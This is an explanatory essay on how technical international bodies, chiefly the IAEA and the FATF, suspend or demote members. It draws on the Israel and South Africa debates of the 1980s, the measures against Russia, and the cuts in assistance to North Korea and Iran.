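# Suspending Members of Technical Bodies: the IAEA, the FATF and the Exclusion of South Africa

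## What it means to suspend a member of a technical body

Suspending a member of an international organisation takes away some or all of its rights while it remains a member and keeps its obligations. Technical bodies are international organisations run by governments that have a narrow, specialised task, such as setting standards, inspecting facilities, sharing out a scarce resource like radio frequencies, or pooling expertise. Occasionally, a group of governments asks one of these bodies to demote a member for conduct that has little to do with its task. South Africa faced this demand over apartheid, and Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. Israel faced it after bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981, though that conduct was more closely related to the body's task because the reactor was under international inspection.

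For most of the period since 1945, organisations with worldwide membership seldom withheld benefits of membership from a state. *Outcasting the Aggressor* (Buscemi, 2022), a legal essay on the measures against Russia, places the notable earlier cases in the 1960s and 1970s, against South Africa and against Portugal for its colonial policy. The rules allowing such measures were then rarely used until 2022. That year, for the first time since the United Nations (UN) was founded, many political and technical organisations withheld benefits of membership from a permanent member of the Security Council, Russia.

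### The bodies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that it stays peaceful. Its founding treaty, the Statute, dates from 1956. The Agency gives its members technical assistance (equipment, training and expert help), sets safety standards, and applies safeguards, the accounting and inspection that show whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 it applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field. All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. Between sessions, a Board of Governors with 35 seats runs the Agency. The outgoing Board designates some members of the next Board because they are advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the others. David Fischer, who helped to negotiate the Statute and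 then worked for the Agency until the 1980s, contrasts the IAEA with the rest of the UN family in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. He writes that most of the others pursue a broad aim such as health or education, whereas the IAEA's fortunes depend on a single technology that can serve as a weapon or as a useful tool.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), based in Paris, writes the international standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The G7 governments founded it in 1989. It has only about 40 members, but regional partner bodies extend its standards to a network of more than 200 jurisdictions. It works mainly through mutual evaluations, peer reviews in which assessors from other countries rate a country's laws and their results. It adopted mutual evaluation reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 (FATF,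 2026).

Among the UN's specialised agencies, the International Telecommunication Union coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits so that one country's transmitters do not interfere with another's. The Universal Postal Union keeps the common rules for delivering mail between countries, and national weather services use the World Meteorological Organization to exchange the observations that everyone's forecasts rely on. Each agency has its own treaty, members and budget, so a state can lose its place in one and keep it in another. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Membership in the United Nations and Its Specialized Agencies* notes that membership in one UN organisation can affect membership in others. Membership can also affect funding. The United States withheld its contributions to UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, after UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011.

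### The ladder of demotion

Suspension is one of several measures an organisation can take against a member. Buscemi sorts the measures that organisations took against Russia between February and June 2022 into four grades: mild (the loss of certain rights to take part), strict (a stop to services), severe (full suspension) and extreme (expulsion). The table below uses slightly finer grades. Its examples come from Buscemi's tally, except the FATF example, which comes from Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency.

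| Measure | What the state loses | Example from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from working groups | A part in drafting, expert work and peer review | The FATF stopped accepting Russian assessors and reviewers for its peer reviews |
| Loss of assistance | Equipment, training, money or expert help | The International Labour Organization halted its non-humanitarian technical cooperation with Russia |
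| Loss of a council seat | A place on a smaller governing organ | The UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council, by 93 votes to 24 with 58 abstentions |
| Rejected credentials | Entry to the meeting, because the body refuses the papers that show whom a delegation represents | The Danube Commission, which oversees navigation on the river, refused the powers of Russia's representatives by 9 votes to 1 |
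| Suspension | Some or all rights of membership | The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a marine science body, suspended Russia by 18 votes to 1 |
| Expulsion | Membership itself | The Council of Europe expelled Russia |

The order is only a rough guide to how much each step hurts. A poor country that depends on the IAEA for radiotherapy equipment may mind losing assistance far more than losing a vote, while a rich country that receives no assistance would hardly notice that step. When a candidate loses a seat because states decline to vote for it, Buscemi calls this an unfriendly act rather than a penalty and leaves it out of her tally. The tally contains one expulsion, by a political organisation. *The Limits of Expulsion* (2025) examines why expulsion is so rare, using Russia's continued membership of major institutions as its case.

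A suspended state remains a member and can keep some of its rights and obligations. The FATF (2023) suspended Russia a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but required it to keep paying its dues and applying the FATF's standards, and Russia kept its rights in the Eurasian Group, one of the regional partner bodies. The FATF (2025) still listed Russia as a member, with an asterisk. In an expulsion, the organisation ends the membership, and the state must apply again if it wants to return. Withdrawal has the same result, but the state makes the decision. The IAEA's Statute provides for suspension and withdrawal, but not for expulsion.

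Moves to suspend or expel a member often lead it to withdraw. Russia announced that it was leaving the UN's tourism organisation shortly before the members voted on suspending it. It quit the Human Rights Council after the General Assembly had suspended it there, and it gave the Council of Europe notice of withdrawal the day before that body expelled it. Buscemi explains that a government that withdraws saves face and can present its departure more favourably to its own public. A body that chooses suspension because it is gentler and keeps the member within reach may therefore lose the member anyway.

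### Technical verdicts

These measures are separate from a technical body's judgments of how well a state does what the body oversees, which follow their own procedures and criteria. The FATF publishes such judgments in two lists. Its grey list names jurisdictions under increased monitoring, which have agreed to fix weaknesses in their defences against illicit finance by set dates. Its blacklist names high-risk jurisdictions with serious weaknesses, against which it calls on other countries to act. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), the blacklist held Iran, North Korea and Myanmar at the end of October 2026. The FATF asked for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for enhanced checks on business with Myanmar.

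The FATF can list a country whether or not it is a member. No country on the blacklist is a member, but South Africa, which is one, was put on the grey list on 24 February 2023. The FATF suspended Russia the same day, as DW's *Anti-money laundering group FATF suspends Russia* (2023) reported. South Africa had weak controls but kept its full rights, and it came off the list in October 2025 after carrying out its plan. Russia, which had lost its rights without appearing on either list, saw no change in its position, as Interfax's *FATF leaves Russia's status unchanged* (2025) noted.

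Being grey-listed or blacklisted by the FATF can do a country more damage than being suspended from it. DW describes grey-listing as a deterrent to investment that often brings a lower credit rating, and blacklisting is worse. This makes listing tempting as a punishment, and Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist Russia to cut its access to financial markets. In February 2025, the FATF's president told AML Intelligence (2025), a trade publication, that suspension was different from grey-listing or blacklisting.

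The IAEA also separates a finding of breach from suspension. Its Board found Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations in June 2025 and reported the matter to the Security Council in September 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Iran lost no membership rights as a result. That same month, the General Conference elected Iran to its General Committee over American opposition, according to Sputnik's *Iran Wins IAEA Committee Seat Despite US Effort to Block It* (2026). (Sputnik is Russian state media, and its source was Iran's Press TV.) The Statute allows the Agency to suspend a member after a finding of breach, but that takes a separate decision by a different organ.

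### The quarrel over universality

In September 1987 Nigeria led an attempt to suspend South Africa from the IAEA. The American energy secretary, John Herrington, condemned apartheid but wanted politics kept out of the Agency because it was a technical organisation. Nigeria's oil minister, Rilwanu Lukman, called the distinction between technical and political "artificial and only selfserving". Both remarks appear in a short newspaper report, The Press' *Clash over S.A. at atomic agency talks* (1987). Diplomats have made versions of both arguments ever since.

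Herrington's view rests on universality, the principle that an international organisation should include every state, whatever its policies. For a technical body, the case for universality is largely practical. If a postal union excludes a country, its network has a gap and the other members' letters don't get through. States can already judge a government's conduct in the UN's political organs, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Western governments also argued in 1987 that a suspended South Africa would have less reason to listen to the Agency.

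Those on Lukman's side regard membership as a benefit that a state forfeits when it defies the purposes of the body. The jurist Wolfgang Friedmann gave this view legal support in 1969, when he argued that international law's essential sanction lies in the privilege of taking part in common activities. Treaty law also partly supports it. Membership rests on a treaty, and as Mańko (2023) explains in *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations*, when one party breaks a provision essential to a treaty's purpose, the others may unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty with that party. Some experts would use this rule to suspend or expel a member, but Buscemi doubts that it fits. Doing nothing can also harm the organisation. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey (2019), in *Suspension and Expulsion of Members of the Council of Europe*, warn that members who fail to cooperate can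 undermine a body's effectiveness and legitimacy.

The advice to take the matter to the Security Council is weak when the accused state or an ally holds a veto there. Russia has one, and Buscemi attributes Ukraine's appeals to every other available institution to that veto. But Lukman's argument is much stronger for some bodies than for others. The IAEA deals with material that can be used in bombs, and its Statute obliges it to notify the Security Council when its work raises questions of peace and security. Lukman's additional charge that a member was building nuclear weapons is therefore relevant to the agency's work. The connection between a land war and marine science is harder to see. Yet most of the organisations that acted against Russia linked the invasion to their own mandates by appealing to values such as the peaceful pursuit of science. If mandates are read that broadly, almost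 any charter would cover almost any war, and the members would still have to choose which wars to punish.

That choice invites the charge of double standards. Klabbers (2022), in *Inclusion and Exclusion in International Organizations*, observes that excluding a state inevitably raises the question of whether the criteria are fair. Buscemi thinks some selectivity is unavoidable because an organisation made up of states is not an impartial third party. The large powers have been inconsistent. The Soviet Union backed the proposal to suspend South Africa in 1987, while in 2022 Russia's delegate at the tourism organisation asked for close cooperation to continue. The United States wanted politics kept out of the IAEA in 1987 and, according to Sputnik, tried to keep Iran off a conference committee there in 2026, though the complaint against Iran, unlike apartheid, concerned nuclear matters.

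### Why the body still needs the member

Even governments that see little value in universal membership face a practical difficulty, because the body usually needs something from the state it wants to demote. Weather services need observations from a pariah state's territory as much as from anywhere else. The FATF needs Russian banks and regulators to keep applying its standards because dirty money moves across borders, which may be one reason it left Russia's obligations in place when it took away the country's rights.

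The IAEA needs access for its inspectors. They rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where a state's declared nuclear material is, which is hard to rebuild once lost. In Iran, the Agency lost it in less than a year. The Director General told the Board in June 2026 that inspectors had had no access for almost a year to the declared facilities struck by military attacks in June 2025, and that the Agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material there (IAEA, 2026). The cause was war and not a demotion, but a government can also use access as a bargaining tool. Iran had already passed a law setting conditions on its cooperation with the Agency, and the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board objected to it. A state that expects to lose its rights could set similar conditions.

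Lukman also answered this objection. He said South Africa had developed its weapons while it was a member, so the Agency had no influence there to lose. His argument is persuasive for a state that is already evading inspection, but much less so for one that lets inspectors in and might stop doing so.

Part of the difficulty goes away if the duty to cooperate does not depend on membership. Most states accept IAEA inspection under agreements they concluded because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 pact against the spread of nuclear arms, and those agreements stand whether or not the state belongs to the Agency. The Agency inspects more states than it has members. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lists 179 members, while 190 states are under safeguards. But a legal duty to cooperate does not guarantee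 access. North Korea withdrew from the IAEA in 1994. The Agency maintained that the inspection agreement remained in force, but its inspectors have had no access to the country since North Korea ordered them out in 2009.

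## Finding the power and the grounds: the IAEA Statute

Governments that want to penalize a member of the IAEA have to find an article of the Statute that allows the penalty and show that the member's conduct fits it. The Statute lets the Agency cut off a member's assistance, take away its vote or suspend it, so the power is fairly easy to find. Grounds for suspension are harder to establish because the Agency may suspend only a member that has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement made under it, and the Statute does not define those words. Governments argued over them in the 1980s, first about Israel and then about South Africa, and related arguments returned in 2025.

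### Article XII.C: from an inspector's report to a penalty

Article XII.C sets out what the Agency does when a state breaks its safeguards undertakings:

1. Inspectors who find non-compliance report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors.
2. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it must call on the state to remedy it at once. It must also report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
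3. If the state does not fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may reduce or stop the assistance that the Agency or any member is giving it. The Board may also call for the return of materials and equipment.
4. The Agency may also suspend the state from the rights of membership, "in accordance with article XIX".

So the Board must ask for a remedy and report the breach, but it need not impose any penalty. It also has considerable freedom over timing, since the article doesn't define a "reasonable time" or set a deadline for the report. The Agency began investigating Iran's undeclared nuclear work in 2002, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* puts the investigation's length at more than three years. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in nearly two decades, according to Alvira's *Compliance Conundrums and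 the Credibility of the IAEA* (2026).

The Board also has to decide what counts as non-compliance, because the Statute does not define it (Fisher and Mayhew 2023). Fisher and Mayhew describe suspension as something the Board may choose to do, but Article XIX gives the final decision to the General Conference. The mistake is understandable, since the Board takes every other decision in the sequence.

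It is more natural to read the reference to Article XIX as applying the whole article, including its requirement that a breach be persistent. But a government could argue that only the article's procedure applies, so that a single uncorrected breach would be enough for suspension. The difference may be small in practice, because a breach continues for as long as the state refuses to correct it.

Governments wrote Article XII.C twelve years before the NPT, when they expected the Agency to supply fuel and equipment for national projects. The article therefore refers to the "recipient" state and to the return of what that state received. Such penalties have little force against a country that built its nuclear programme without the Agency's help.

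### Article XIX.A: unpaid dues

A member automatically loses its vote in the Agency once its unpaid contributions equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two years. The General Conference can let the member vote anyway if it accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. The majority needed for this waiver is open to argument, because the Statute does not list the waiver among the decisions that need two-thirds but does require two-thirds for "financial questions".

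Article XIX.A takes away only the vote. The member keeps its seat and its right to assistance, and it can recover the vote by paying. It can also avoid losing the vote by paying just enough. In October 1986, India's delegate complained that South Africa had again escaped Article XIX.A by paying a carefully calculated part of its arrears just in time, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Ninety-Second Plenary Meeting* (1987). Opponents of a government that pays its dues therefore have to turn to Article XIX.B.

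### Article XIX.B: suspension

Article XIX.B allows the General Conference to suspend a member that has persistently violated the Statute or an agreement it made under the Statute. Suspension requires a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting in the Conference. Because the article says the Conference "may" suspend, it is free to decline even when these conditions are met.

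Under Article V.C, the Conference needs a two-thirds majority for suspensions, financial questions and amendments to the Statute. It decides everything else by a simple majority, including whether other types of question should need two-thirds. Abstentions do not count, so the number of votes required depends on how many members vote for or against. In September 1982, 43 states voted to suspend Israel, 27 voted against and 16 abstained. The proposal failed because it needed 47 of the 70 votes cast. If all of today's 179 members voted, suspension would take 120 votes, and 60 states could block it.

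The Board decides everything except the size of the budget by a simple majority, unless it chooses to require a larger one. If all 35 governors voted, a recommendation to suspend would therefore need 18 votes. Changes to the Board's composition have made this easier than the original text suggested. In that version, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1958), the Conference elected only ten governors and the outgoing Board designated the rest, who were always the majority. After later amendments the Conference elects 22 of the 35, so elected members could now pass a recommendation without any votes from the designated nuclear powers.

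Governments have also disagreed about what counts as a recommendation. In June 1981 the Board recommended that the Conference "consider" the consequences of Israel's attack, including suspension. The following year India treated this as sufficient, but the United States replied that the Board had never recommended suspension itself. The American objection seems right, since the Board had only advised the Conference to discuss suspension. The sponsors of the 1986 resolution on South Africa were more careful. They had the Conference ask the Board to consider recommending suspension, and the Board recommended it in June 1987.

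| Measure | Ground | Who decides | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of non-compliance | Breach of safeguards undertakings | Board | Simple |
| Cut in assistance, or call to return materials | No full correction within a reasonable time | Board | Simple |
| Loss of vote | Arrears of two years' dues | Automatic, though the Conference may waive it | None |
| Suspension | Persistent violation | Conference, on the Board's recommendation | Simple in the Board, two-thirds in the Conference |

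The Conference can get round these requirements when it checks delegations' credentials, because it can reject them by a simple majority with no recommendation from the Board. The US State Department's *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981) records that American officials expected Iraq to try this against Israel that year. The UN's Legal Counsel had advised the General Assembly in 1970 that rejecting credentials that are in order, when no rival government claims the seat, amounts to suspending a member without meeting the UN Charter's conditions for suspension.

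### Articles III.B.4 and III.C: the Security Council and political conditions

Article III.B.4, which contains the duty to notify the Security Council, adds that the Agency "may also take the measures open to it under this Statute", including those in Article XII.C. The Agency can therefore act without waiting for the Council, even if a member vetoes action there. But the article gives it no additional penalties. The US delegate stressed this limit in 1982, arguing that the Statute gave the Agency no mandate to enforce the Council's resolutions and that the Council itself had condemned Israel without imposing sanctions.

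Article III.C forbids the Agency to attach political, economic, military or other conditions to assistance if they are incompatible with the Statute. The Board can clearly still stop assistance under Article XII.C, because the Statute itself provides for that, but a cut for other reasons is much harder to reconcile with Article III.C. When the Conference stopped Israel's technical assistance in 1981, it did so by an ordinary resolution, without a Board finding of non-compliance. According to the US State Department, nobody asked whether the resolution needed a simple or a two-thirds majority, and the vote of 51 to 8 would have satisfied either. The department also thought the Statute gave no ground for denying assistance to a country merely because some of its facilities were outside safeguards.

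### The legal opinion of 1988

By September 1988, the Board's recommendation to suspend South Africa had been before the Conference for more than a year, and delegates were still unsure what suspension would do. On 21 September, Mexico asked for legal advice on behalf of the Group of 77, the main caucus of developing countries. It asked how suspension differed from expulsion and how a suspended member would recover its rights. The Agency's Legal Adviser replied within two days, and the Secretariat circulated the reply as the IAEA's *Legal Opinion on the Suspension of a Member State* (1988).

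The Legal Adviser confirmed that the Agency, unlike the UN, cannot expel a member. Article XIX.B suspends a state's exercise of "privileges and rights", which implies that the state is still a member. Even a unanimous vote could not end a state's membership unless the members first amended the Statute.

The Statute does not list the rights that a suspended state would lose, so the Legal Adviser worked them out. He began with those that the Statute clearly ties to membership. The state could not attend or vote in the General Conference, stand for election to the Board, receive technical or financial assistance, or get the documents that the Secretariat routinely sends to members. He then added benefits inferred from the Agency's practice: research contracts, sales of equipment and materials to the Agency, and the hosting of its meetings. He did not discuss whether suspension would remove a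 state already on the Board, or stop one from joining it by designation rather than election. It would be odd to shut a suspended state out of the Conference but let it govern the Agency from the Board.

A suspended state's duties would continue, because Article XIX.B deals only with rights. The state would still have to pay its share of the regular budget and give the Agency the legal status and immunities that its staff need to work in the country. If it stopped paying, it would eventually fall under Article XIX.A as well, and could return from suspension without a vote. It could also withdraw by written notice under Article XVIII, after which it would owe only that year's dues and whatever it had promised in agreements for Agency projects.

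The Legal Adviser reasoned that safeguards agreements would also remain in force, because the Agency had never required states to be members, or to enjoy the rights of membership, in order to conclude or keep them. The same applied to the multilateral conventions that states had concluded under the Agency's auspices.

This part of the opinion answered a common argument against suspending South Africa. In 1987 Uruguay's delegate had warned that suspension would put the country beyond the reach of controls, and Costa Rica's delegate had feared losing track of South African uranium exports. Legally, suspension would have had neither effect. But in 1986 the United States had made a more careful version of the argument, that South Africa, if suspended, would be less likely to accept inspection at plants where it was not yet required to allow it. The opinion could not settle that question, because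 it depended on how the South African government would behave.

The Statute has no provision on how a suspended member regains its rights. The Legal Adviser described suspension as pressure that is temporary by definition and that the Agency could lift once the reasons for it had gone. He assumed that the Board and the Conference must both act to restore a member's rights, since both must act to suspend them. Neither body's rules list restoration among the questions that need a two-thirds majority, so a simple majority would normally be enough. If all 179 members voted in the Conference, 90 votes could restore the rights of a state, compared with the 120 needed to suspend them.

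However, the rules also let the Conference decide, by a simple majority, that a further question needs two-thirds. Opponents of a suspended state could use this to require two-thirds for restoration, and 60 members could then block it. The Board could also hold up restoration if its recommendation is necessary, which the Legal Adviser assumed but did not present as a settled rule.

Neither the Statute nor the opinion sets a maximum length for a suspension or a date for reviewing it, gives the accused state a right to a hearing, or specifies who decides when the reasons for the suspension no longer apply. It is also unclear whether the Conference could withdraw only some of a state's rights. The Legal Adviser did not discuss what counts as a persistent violation because Mexico had not asked.

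### Two readings of "persistently violated"

Throughout the 1980s, the United States defended a narrow reading, under which a member could be suspended only for repeatedly breaking a provision of the Statute or of an agreement under it. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983), the American delegate argued in the debate of 24 September 1982 that Israel's attack on the Iraqi reactor breached no specific article or agreement, and that a single act could not be persistent.

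Supporters of suspension preferred a broad reading that brings in the UN Charter through two other articles. Article III.B.1 requires the Agency to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. Article IV.B requires the Board and the Conference to consider whether an applicant is able and willing to follow the Charter's purposes and principles. Tunisia relied on Article IV.B in 1982, and Iraq on Article III.B. The Conference endorsed the combination in a September resolution, the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1987). In the preamble, it accused South Africa of persistently violating international law and the UN's purposes and principles, "upon which the IAEA's activities are based" under those two articles.

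The narrow reading fits the text better. Article III.B.1 imposes a duty on the Agency, not on its members, as the American delegate observed in 1986. Article IV.B governs the admission of new members, and the drafters did not repeat its test in Article XIX. Supporters of the broader reading can fairly ask why a state should have to promise good behaviour on entry and then be free to abandon it the next day. But the test never applied to the founding members, who joined under Article IV.A simply by signing and ratifying. The UN Charter also allows the expulsion of a member that has persistently violated the Charter's "Principles", whereas Article XIX.B refers to the "provisions" of the Statute, a narrower term.

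A second objection is that the Agency is not competent to determine whether a member has violated the UN Charter. Britain's delegate raised it in 1986, speaking for the European Community. The Netherlands repeated it in 1987, and the United States called any attempt to read the Charter into the Statute "impermissible", according to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Second Plenary Meeting* (1988). The objection is weaker when a UN body has already made the judgment. The Security Council had found that Israel's attack clearly violated the Charter, so the IAEA did not need to decide that for itself. It would still have needed a rule making a breach of the Charter a ground for suspension.

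Many Western delegates opposed suspension on the principle of universality. Iraq's delegate replied in 1982 that the Statute nowhere mentions this principle, and that Article XIX.B would have no effect if universality ruled out every suspension. Both points are correct, but they show only that the Agency can suspend a member on some grounds, not that it can suspend one for breaching the Charter.

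### An armed attack, a refusal of inspections and a racial policy

No article of the Statute forbids a member to bomb a nuclear plant, so under the narrow reading a single attack meets neither test. Several delegates who deplored Israel's raid, including Sweden's and Argentina's, called for a new convention to protect nuclear facilities, which suggests that they saw a gap in the existing rules. In September 2025, Iran proposed a resolution to ban such attacks but withdrew it (Manila Bulletin, *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure*, 2025).

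The question had returned that June, when Israel struck Iranian nuclear sites. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, regarded attacks on nuclear facilities as violations of international law and of the Statute. But an American official, in remarks carried by Janglo's *US says IAEA censure of Iran not tied to Israeli offensive*, said that Israel had broken neither the Statute nor any agreement with the Agency. Grossi's office gives his position weight, but it is hard to name the provision that an attacker breaks.

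Under the broad reading, an attack can be a breach because it can violate the Charter, but that does not make the breach persistent. In 1982 India got round this problem by focusing on what followed the raid. The Security Council had called on Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats and to place its nuclear facilities under safeguards. The Conference had given Israel a year to comply, and India said the only remaining question was whether it had done so. Tunisia added that Israel was still threatening to repeat the attack. This is the best case for calling one raid a persistent violation, but it treats continued defiance of the Security Council, rather than the raid itself, as the offence.

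It would also reach well beyond Israel. The Israeli delegate replied that if such political requirements existed, many members, and Iraq in particular, could be suspended. He had a point about consistency. Iraq itself later struck nuclear installations in its war with Iran, and according to *Echoes of the Past*, a study by the security think tank BASIC, no UN or IAEA resolution directly condemned it for doing so.

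Whether a state must admit inspectors depends on whether it has agreed to inspections. Iran has a safeguards agreement dating from 1974. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* explains that Iran's 2025 law suspended all cooperation with the Agency until Iran received assurances about the security of its facilities and scientists and recognition of a right to enrich uranium. If a state keeps turning away inspectors whom its agreement obliges it to admit, it can be suspended even on the narrow reading. Iran would no doubt answer that the attacks had made normal inspection impossible, and the Statute does not specify how many refusals, or how many months of refusal, make a violation persistent.

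A state that has never accepted inspection of a particular plant is in a different position, because the Statute does not make safeguards a condition of membership. In the 1980s Israel and South Africa both kept important facilities outside safeguards, but neither had joined the NPT. In the debate reported in the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Twelfth Plenary Meeting* (1988), Argentina's delegate argued that the General Conference could not impose safeguards on an unwilling member even by consensus. Britain was pressing South Africa to join the NPT, but thought it unreasonable to take away a member's rights over slow negotiations.

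India argued in 1986 that South Africa's persistent disregard of the Agency's resolutions was a sufficient ground for suspension. But Article V.D lets the Conference make only recommendations to members, and a member does not break the Statute by ignoring one. The broad reading would support suspension only if the member's refusal also defied the UN, as Israel's did after the Security Council's call in 1981.

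Apartheid presents the opposite problem from the single attack. It was undoubtedly persistent, since South Africa had written racial discrimination into its constitution and practised it for decades, but it had little connection with nuclear energy. The narrow reading gives no ground for suspension, because the Statute does not regulate how members govern themselves, while the broad reading gives a clear one. Venezuela's delegate tried to limit the consequences in 1987 by arguing that a state with constitutional racism was a unique exception to the rule that a technical body should leave such matters alone. The 1987 resolution contains no such limit. A majority that adopted its wording as a general rule could suspend any government with a long record of violating human rights, and Britain warned in 1988 against linking a country's internal policies to its membership.

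### Who settles the dispute

The General Conference endorsed the broad reading in 1987, but this did not settle the law. The endorsement appeared in the preamble to a resolution that postponed the decision on South Africa, and the United States announced before the vote that it would not consider itself bound by that interpretation. The Legal Adviser's opinion the next year did not address the grounds for suspension.

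Article XVII sends disputes over the Statute to the International Court of Justice if negotiation fails. Only states can be parties to a case there, so a suspended member would have to sue another member rather than the Agency. Alternatively, the Board or the Conference could ask the Court for an advisory opinion, with authorisation from the UN General Assembly. *On the Degradation of the Constitutional Environment of the United Nations* (1983), an editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law* that condemned the campaign against Israel as unconstitutional, considered this option but doubted it would work. The majority behind a disputed suspension would have to vote to let the Court examine it.

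## Cutting assistance before touching membership

Governments that cannot prove a persistent violation, or cannot win a two-thirds vote in the General Conference to punish one, can instead stop a state's technical assistance from the IAEA while leaving its seat and vote alone. The Conference did this to Israel in 1981, and the Board of Governors did it to North Korea in 1994 and to Iran in 2007.

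A cut in assistance is easier to adopt than suspension. Under Article XII.C the Board can order one by a simple majority, without asking the Conference, and the Board meets every few months while the Conference meets once a year. The Agency also delivers assistance through separate projects, so the Board can stop some and continue others. Governments that would never vote to exclude a member from meetings may still agree that a state suspected of building a bomb should not receive nuclear training. Article II of the Statute gives that view some support, since it requires the Agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Governors can therefore defend a cut as a precaution even if they disagree about punishment.

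A cut in assistance should also be easier to reverse than a suspension. The Board can restore assistance by another simple majority, without anyone having to settle whether the Conference must agree. This applies only if the Board acted on its own authority, as it did against North Korea. In Iran's case the UN Security Council set the terms, and the Board could not relax them until the Council did.

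### North Korea, 1994

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and the Agency soon found inconsistencies in the country's declarations. As Fischer recounts, North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it in one operation in 1990. The Agency's analyses suggested several operations, so the undeclared amount might be grams or kilograms. North Korea refused to open two suspected waste stores that could have helped to determine the amount, and in April 1993 the Board found it in breach of its agreement.

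The Board waited another 14 months before it cut assistance. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its small reactor at Nyongbyon. Inspectors wanted to set aside certain fuel rods and measure them later, to check North Korea's claim that this was the reactor's first load of fuel. North Korea refused and kept unloading. By early June the inspectors had lost the chance to do this, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) calls the situation irreversible.

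On 10 June the Board found that North Korea was "continuing to widen its non-compliance". Citing Article XII.C, it stopped all non-medical assistance and reported the matter to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Fischer writes that it stopped all assistance, but the Agency's own report records the medical exception. A day earlier, the Moscow Times' *IAEA Set to Penalize North Korea* reported that the draft protected medical aid, including scanning equipment. Eighteen of the 35 governors, a majority, sponsored that draft. China opposed a UN embargo on its ally North Korea but did not vote in North Korea's favour at the Board (Whitaker 1994, *UN nuclear agency takes first crack at N Korea*).

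The cut involved very little money. An IAEA source told Reuters that North Korea received about $250,000 worth of help a year. By Whitaker's figures, Koreans living in Japan sent North Korea at least $400 million a year, some 1,600 times as much.

North Korea nevertheless said the same day that it would no longer guarantee the continuity of safeguards and would ask the only two inspectors in the country to leave. Three days later it withdrew from the Agency with immediate effect. In a note reproduced in the IAEA's *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994), the foreign minister blamed the Board for imposing "sanctions" that violated the country's sovereign rights and dignity. By leaving, North Korea presumably also gave up the medical assistance that the Board had spared, since the Agency gives assistance to members.

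The cut probably did not drive North Korea out by itself. Fifteen months earlier, North Korea had given notice that it was leaving the NPT, although it later suspended that decision, and the United States was already seeking an international embargo. The loss of $250,000 a year can hardly have mattered much. But the cut was the first penalty the Agency had imposed on the country, and it gave the government a formal act to protest against.

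A state that leaves the Agency can use its departure as an excuse to refuse inspections, even if its safeguards agreement still requires them. North Korea's agreement outlasted its membership, and inspectors stayed at Nyongbyon after Jimmy Carter, the former US president, went to Pyongyang to calm the crisis. In July, however, North Korea restricted them to replacing seals and maintaining cameras at two facilities. On 22 July its officials read the inspectors a note that gave the withdrawal from the Agency as one reason for refusing inspections North Korea had accepted in February.

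North Korea let the inspectors do more in September, after progress in its talks with the United States. The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October. North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and related plants, and an American-led consortium was to supply two new reactors at a cost of about $4 billion, 16,000 times North Korea's annual IAEA assistance. According to the IAEA, the Security Council then asked the Agency to monitor the freeze. The framework did not mention North Korea rejoining the Agency. North Korea has not rejoined, and the Board has never had occasion to restore its assistance.

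### Iran, 2006 and 2007

The pressure to cut Iran's assistance came from the Security Council. Iran was enriching uranium, a process that makes reactor fuel and, taken further, material for bombs. On 23 December 2006 the Council adopted resolution 1737, which ordered Iran to stop and limited the IAEA's technical cooperation with Iran to food, agricultural, medical, safety or other humanitarian purposes. The resolution made an exception for projects connected with light-water reactors, the common type of power reactor, but banned any help with enrichment, extracting plutonium from used fuel, or heavy-water projects.

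The Agency is not a member of the UN, so the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, had to explain to the Board why the resolution mattered to the Agency. His paper, the IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007), gave two reasons. The UN Charter obliges UN members to carry out the Council's binding decisions both directly and "through their action in the appropriate international agencies", so UN members on the Board had to act accordingly there. The Agency's agreement with the UN also requires it to consider any Council resolution that concerns it.

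The Council therefore supplied grounds that the Board would otherwise have had to find in the Statute, so the Board could act without a new finding under Article XII.C. It could also answer anyone who called the cut a political condition of the kind that Article III.C forbids. Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, still called the decision illegal and said that the Council had dictated it at the expense of the Agency's professional independence, according to the Wikinews report *IAEA suspends nuclear aid for Iran*. Soltanieh was right that the Council had set the test, but the governments on the Board had accepted a duty to carry out the Council's decisions when they joined the UN.

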